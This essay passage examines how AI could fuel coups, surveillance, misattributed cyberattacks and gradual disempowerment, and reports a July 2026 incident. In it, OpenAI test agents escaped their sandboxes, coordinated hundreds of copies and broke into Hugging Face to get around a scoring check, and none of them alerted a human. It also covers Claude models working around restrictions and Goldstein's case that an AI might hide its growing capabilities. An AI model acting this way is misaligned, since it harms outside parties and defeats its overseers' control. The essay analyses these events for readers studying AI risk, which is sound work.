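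The third concern is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Struggles between a leader and the courts, legislature and opposition can last for years, with many moves on both sides. If only the leader had AI that could plan and argue better than any human adviser, the others might lose repeatedly without breaking any rule themselves. (AI can already out-argue expert persuaders in writing, but its effect on elections so far seems small.)

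### Which tasks still need people?

No army can operate without people today. AI has reduced some military staffs, as when about 20 soldiers using the AI system Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000, but the people they replaced worked at desks. People still have to guard parliament buildings, repair vehicles and keep the electricity on, and most of that work will be harder to automate than sorting intelligence.

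Governing a country takes even more people than seizing power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. AI might replace the people who refuse to cooperate, but replacing a country's engineers, nurses and truck drivers would require far more automation than replacing a general's staff. Until that is possible, strikes and resignations would remain a serious threat to any new ruler.

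Coups have never needed a majority, so this objection weakens the argument less than one might expect. Officers in a stable democracy expect almost everyone else to defend the constitution, and this expectation protects the democracy by making a plotter's chance of success look tiny. AI could change that expectation well before it could replace an army. In the earlier example, an officer who dislikes the plotters joins when *p* is above 60%. If officers learned that a tenth of the armed forces consisted of machines that would obey the plotters whatever happened, their estimates of *p* would rise, and some might change sides before any machine fired a shot.

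Rival institutions could prevent an AI-enabled coup if they had comparable systems. Plotters will find it hard to get exclusive access to advanced AI as long as several companies have similarly capable models and courts, legislatures and opposition parties can use them. However, having many systems offers little protection if they are copies of one model, because every copy would share any hidden loyalty in the original. AI could also help loyal officers find out quickly and safely that most of their colleagues agree with them, so a minority could no longer win because the majority didn't know its own size. Plotters with wide support could use AI in the same way to learn how much support they have.

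A company may also refuse to let a government use its systems in certain ways, as Anthropic did with fully autonomous weapons, but the government can punish it for refusing. This check is also fragile because it depends on a few executives, who could have ambitions of their own.

The most direct remedy would be to build AI that refuses to take part in a seizure of power, as a conscientious soldier would. It might be more reliable than a soldier, because nobody could threaten its family. But the law is often unclear in a crisis. In Madagascar, Randrianirina claimed that the High Constitutional Court had ordered him to take power, though Chin notes that a day earlier he had said his council had suspended the court's powers. The Institute for Security Studies' *The Madagascar upheaval* reports that the court's president declared the presidency vacant. An AI system that followed the court's latest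 order might well have helped him.

### Outsiders or leaders already in office

In 1992, Hugo Chávez, then a Venezuelan army officer, led a coup that had wide support but failed. Singh attributes the failure partly to the plotters' garbled message. Chávez won the presidency in the 1998 election. He and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, then gradually weakened the courts and the legislature until, by 2020, most observers considered the country authoritarian.

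Davidson calls the gradual kind an "executive coup" and thinks AI makes it much more plausible. This seems right, because a junior officer or a terrorist group would first have to obtain powerful AI, whereas a president or prime minister can order it through normal purchasing. The leader also has legal authority over the armed forces, and officials are used to obeying. AI company executives could also be dangerous because they control the systems before any government does, but they would start without an army or a claim to rule.

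Leaders already try to stay in office past their term limits without AI. Wits University's *Extra-constitutional changes of government in Africa* (2026), an article about leaders who refuse to leave when their terms end, counts twenty changes to African constitutions since 2003. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé pushed through a referendum that let him run for a third term, and special forces overthrew him in 2021. Powell and Thyne's data include the soldiers' coup but not Condé's referendum, because the referendum didn't remove a sitting executive. If a leader used AI to stay in power illegally, that would not appear in the coup data either.

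South Korea provides the best recent evidence that unwilling soldiers can stop a leader. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but many of them held back. Lawmakers got into the chamber and voted to cancel martial law about two and a half hours after he declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it partly credited this outcome to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that obeyed the president promptly might have cleared the building before the vote.

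### Erosion and surveillance

A sudden AI-enabled takeover remains hypothetical, while democratic backsliding is common. The University of Gothenburg found it in nearly a quarter of the world's countries in 2025. Africa, the region with the most coups, had three attempts that year. Backsliding was well under way before ChatGPT, so most of this is baseline risk. Nobody has shown how much of the recent backsliding, if any, is due to AI.

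AI surveillance could reduce the number of people a repressive government has to employ. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as a large network of informers. Much of their work was listening, reading and filing, which software can now do. A government with fewer staff also has fewer people who might leak documents, warn a friend or refuse to continue.

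The best measurements come from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition technology with records of protests. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. This is fairly strong evidence that surveillance helps an existing autocracy keep control. It can't show that surveillance turns democracies into autocracies, because China was not a democracy at any point in the period studied. The evidence is also limited to facial recognition, which is far less capable than advanced AI.

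Democracies use AI surveillance too. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were using it, including 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Wealth probably explains much of the difference, and the figures are now old. From these figures, owning the technology seems to matter less than whether judges and journalists can find out how the government uses it. Democratic erosion weakens judges and journalists, so a government that bought a system to catch thieves could later use it to watch the opposition.

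Democratic erosion usually leaves time to resist, because a leader has to win over or replace officials one institution at a time. Cheaper surveillance and obedient AI could shorten that process. Erosion can also make a sudden takeover more dangerous, because a country that had already lost its independent courts would have less chance of stopping one.

### Why this case is hard to classify

AI is an amplifier here by definition, since nobody would seize power without wanting it. But "amplifier" may be a poor description of what AI would do in a stable democracy, because it implies that AI would make an existing danger only somewhat larger.

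As an invented example, suppose a leader in such a country has a 2% chance each year of trying to seize total power by force, and the armed forces would go along with 1% of these attempts. The chance of a successful seizure would be 0.02% a year, or 0.5% over 25 years. If AI raised the 1% to 50%, the chance would be 1% a year, or 22% over 25 years. Leaders who expected to succeed would probably also try more often.

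In a country where half of all coup attempts already succeed, even AI that guaranteed success could only double the risk, unless it also led to more attempts. AI could add the most coup risk where the baseline is low, because unwilling soldiers now prevent nearly all of the harm in those countries. This differs from great-power war, where AI adds the most danger when the baseline is high. A long record without coups is therefore less reassuring than it seems, since AI may remove the restraint that produced it.

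The evidence that AI could reduce coup plotters' need for willing soldiers is still indirect. Past coups show convincingly that plotters depend on other people's cooperation. Any estimate of how far AI could replace that cooperation is a forecast, because no government has yet automated enough of its forces to test it. Some of the relevant facts are easy to observe, such as who can give orders to a military AI system and whether anyone outside the chain of command can inspect it.

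Plotters who relied on AI would also take a risk that earlier plotters did not. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, with few people left to control it, so a misaligned system could easily seize power for itself. A human coup attempt could then end with no human faction in control.

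## The break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. No government, faction or criminal gang ordered the attack, and neither did anyone at OpenAI. In the wars, elections and coups discussed so far, AI at most amplified what people were already trying to do. The break-in is a better test of whether AI can also cause instability on its own.

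OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on its own computers. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company wanted to learn what the models could do, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

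Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and agents stuck on these tasks found ways to reach the internet and each other, and began leaving messages on an improvised message board. Two investigators from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

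The agents divided the work, and a few of them coordinated hundreds of others. They took over a program that another company's customer was running in the cloud and used it as a base. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of its machines.

### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' commands that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues could also read the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and reached a different conclusion. They used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score their work, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand or obtain the scoring program,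 while for about 30% it was to find solutions or earlier attempts.

Most of the agents didn't need to steal an answer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they were looking for a way to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it, so they could have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

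Nothing in these records suggests hostility towards Hugging Face or a plan to gain political power. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% joined in. A few refused. During the attack, one agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, on the grounds that this would be manipulative. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

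These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential material from their report. The three of them had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and they can't rule out that it misled them. A model's written reasoning may also omit what drives its behaviour. The number of agents involved is therefore more certain than the account of their motives.

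### The harm, OpenAI's response and the lawsuit

The known harm was small. The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, according to a later Hugging Face summary quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also obtained passwords and other credentials, so Hugging Face had to replace these and rebuild some of its systems. It found no tampering with the models that the public downloads. OpenAI says that some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset, but that its own customers' data were unaffected.

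OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model, paused some training of its newest models and strengthened the barriers around its tests. It also now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

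OpenAI's account also shows that it missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who dealt with it didn't know what the board meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring the models' reasoning but was not using it on these tests. The company says the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

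California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit relies on a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices and accuses the company of deceiving the public. The suit also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then obstructed the state's inquiry. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the attorney general's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". This is a weak defence against the charge of foreseeability, since a problem shared by all of a company's competitors should be easier to foresee. No court has ruled on the allegations.

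Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as OpenAI's agents did. In one case from July, a small Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. These actions did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but a false police report or a disrupted government website has more to do with politics than a stolen dataset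 does.

### Does this make AI an independent source?

The July attack shows that AI can be an independent source of at least one kind of harm, since no human group was seeking conflict or power. OpenAI wanted a test result, and nobody wanted Hugging Face hacked. AI's role is also unusually clear, because the attack could not have happened without the agents. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, describes the attack as the first known case of a model apparently carrying out a whole cyberattack on its own, but says the techniques were mostly familiar.

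In this attack, AI caused a serious incident without any human conflict behind it, but AI has not yet caused a political breakdown in this way. The attack is not an example of political instability, since no government lost authority and no country came closer to war. It also wasn't a lasting loss of control, because people could still shut the agents out and stop the tests. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances.

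A pessimist could reply that these agents were unusually easy to catch, since they caused an outage and wrote down much of what they were doing. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is speculation, but more careful agents would have left less evidence.

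### When a government blames the wrong attacker

Such an accident is most likely to become political if a state mistakes it for a rival's attack. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not which model it was or whose. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI announced its involvement five days after the disclosure. The alert that led to the discovery was about OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were still attacking, so the discovery might have taken longer if they had stopped after Hugging Face.

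A victim often has to act before it knows who attacked it. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a company may have to notify the authorities before it can tell whether the attacker was a criminal group, a state or a laboratory running a test. A government under attack has the same problem, and its choices are more dangerous.

Schneier says the break-in would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. It would certainly have led to angry statements. But states often break into each other's computers without going to war, and five datasets would be an unlikely reason to start one. The danger would be much greater if agents disrupted a power grid or a military network while American and Chinese forces were already facing each other near Taiwan.

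More accidents could also stop officials from retaliating against real attacks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rival state breaks into a country's power network 20 times a year and runaway AI agents do so once. With no other evidence, officials could be 95% sure that any given break-in was the rival's work. If they retaliate whenever they are at least 90% sure, they will retaliate against the rival by mistake once a year. If there are five such accidents a year instead, confidence falls to 80%, and the officials never retaliate, even against the 20 real attacks. The rival can also blame its own attacks on runaway agents, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. Better ways of tracing attacks would help with both problems.

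RAND tested how people would respond to this kind of uncertainty in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs that began in the spring of 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. In the first round, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second round, a week later in the scenario, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

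In the first round, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

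These responses conflict, because a government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. A government that guessed wrong could therefore turn an accident into a confrontation with the country whose cooperation it most needed. The players also favoured more aggressive action because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

The players proposed some steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs they also said that a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, would help. So far, Trump and Xi have only agreed to discuss such a channel.

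The exercise is limited evidence of how governments would act. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and the rest were mostly analysts. Nobody played the Chinese government, which would have had its own suspicions. The game also gave the players the correct answer after a week, whereas a real government might never get one that its rivals accepted. Smith and colleagues don't report how often the players chose each option, so the exercise can't show how likely a mistaken attack on China would be. It does show that the players' choice of response depended on a fact that none of them had.

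### Could AI and humanity go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers a much more extreme possibility. He imagines AI systems that have roughly human abilities, can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with ours, and are powerful enough to fight. He argues that the main causes of war in Fearon's bargaining theory would be especially strong between people and AI.

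One is hidden information. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do and even harder to understand how it works. The two sides could also interpret the same evidence very differently, so they might disagree about who would win.

Another is the difficulty of trusting promises. In the earlier example, state B preferred to fight because it expected A to become strong enough to abandon any deal. Humanity could be in B's position with an AI system. Suppose the AI system has a 5% chance of winning a conflict today and a 60% chance later, and each side loses 10 units by fighting, out of the 100 in dispute. People can expect 85 units per period if they act now. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this period and 50 in each later one. They do better by acting now if they value each period at more than 30% of the one before. An AI system that could work this out would have a reason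 to hide its growing capabilities, which would make the information problem worse.

Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a river or a border, or avoid certain weapons, because both sides recognise the same line. There may be no such obvious line between people and software running in data centres all over the world. His remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow, and a place in political institutions for AI systems, so that they have something to lose from fighting.

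The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems would have lasting goals that they would fight for. The July agents had goals that conflicted with OpenAI's instructions, and their abilities surprised the company. But they were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to bargain over anything. The argument also assumes that AI systems would form one side, which isn't obvious. Some of the agents refused to help and others got in each other's way, and people have never acted as one side either. A conflict between mixed groups of people and AI systems seems more plausible than a war between humans and AI, and it would be much harder to separate from ordinary politics.

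### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever attacked them or tried to seize power. Its premise is that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Anyone who can withhold what an institution needs has some influence over it, even without a vote.

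If AI does more of the work that citizens do now, their influence over the government shrinks. For example, if a government got 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and AI reduced that share to 20%, a general strike would threaten a fifth of its revenue instead of most of it. States funded mainly by oil are a rough comparison, since they depend less on their citizens' work and often give them less say.

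No single step needs to look like a takeover. A company may replace its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry may let software assess claims because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses of human influence would reinforce each other. Those who own or run the AI economy could gain more influence over laws, and those laws could speed up the replacement of people. AI-made news and entertainment could make these changes seem normal.

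There is good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, because people would still own property and have votes, and could use AI to protect their interests. An honest AI adviser, for example, might warn voters of a problem long before a human expert noticed it. But property and votes are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less to fear from ignoring their rights. The need for willing soldiers, which has stopped some coups, protects people in the same way, by making anyone who wants power depend on their cooperation.

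The evidence so far is thin. The small decline in call-centre employment is far from showing that a state can do without its people. Gradual disempowerment would also be hard to recognise in data on political instability. A country whose citizens had lost the power to strike or rebel might look very stable because it had no coups or riots.

### Are people still the root cause?

People who think human conflict is the larger threat can reply that human choices remain the root cause. Recorded Future comes close to this view when it calls the July attack a governance failure, and the facts strongly support it. OpenAI's staff built the agents, gave them tasks that may have been impossible, left safeguards off and restarted the tests after an outage. When OpenAI later ran the same test with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service, its models were over a hundred times less likely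 to compromise infrastructure. Gradual disempowerment would similarly consist of millions of decisions to buy or install AI, many of them made by people.

But the reply is true of every AI system, because people build all of them. It is also true of a bridge that collapses because an engineer miscalculated, and nobody would call that a case of human conflict. OpenAI's staff made mistakes, but they were not fighting anyone. AI would be an amplifier in this case only if human conflict, and not just human choices, had caused the break-in.

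Better monitoring at OpenAI probably would have protected Hugging Face, but a peace treaty between the United States and China would not have. Threats of retaliation can discourage a government from ordering an attack, but they do little to prevent one that no government ordered. Peace might still help indirectly by reducing the pressure to skip testing.

It also affects who is legally responsible. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program by the student Robert Morris that spread out of control across the early internet, and asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the same computer crime law. One difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and an appeals court ruled that this was enough to convict him even if he didn't mean to do damage. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter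 Hugging Face's computers. California's civil suit instead concerns how the company ran its tests and what it told the public. Insisting on human responsibility is useful in that suit, because a company should not be able to blame its product for going rogue.

The same label can mislead people trying to predict the next incident. If careless staff were the only cause of the July attack, a more careful company has little to worry about. But if capable agents tend to look for ways around any obstacle, careful companies will have incidents too, though probably fewer. Anthropic's report is some evidence for the second explanation, but companies choose what to publish about their own failures. Comparing companies fairly would require every major laboratory to report its incidents by the same rules, including how many tests it ran and how many went wrong.
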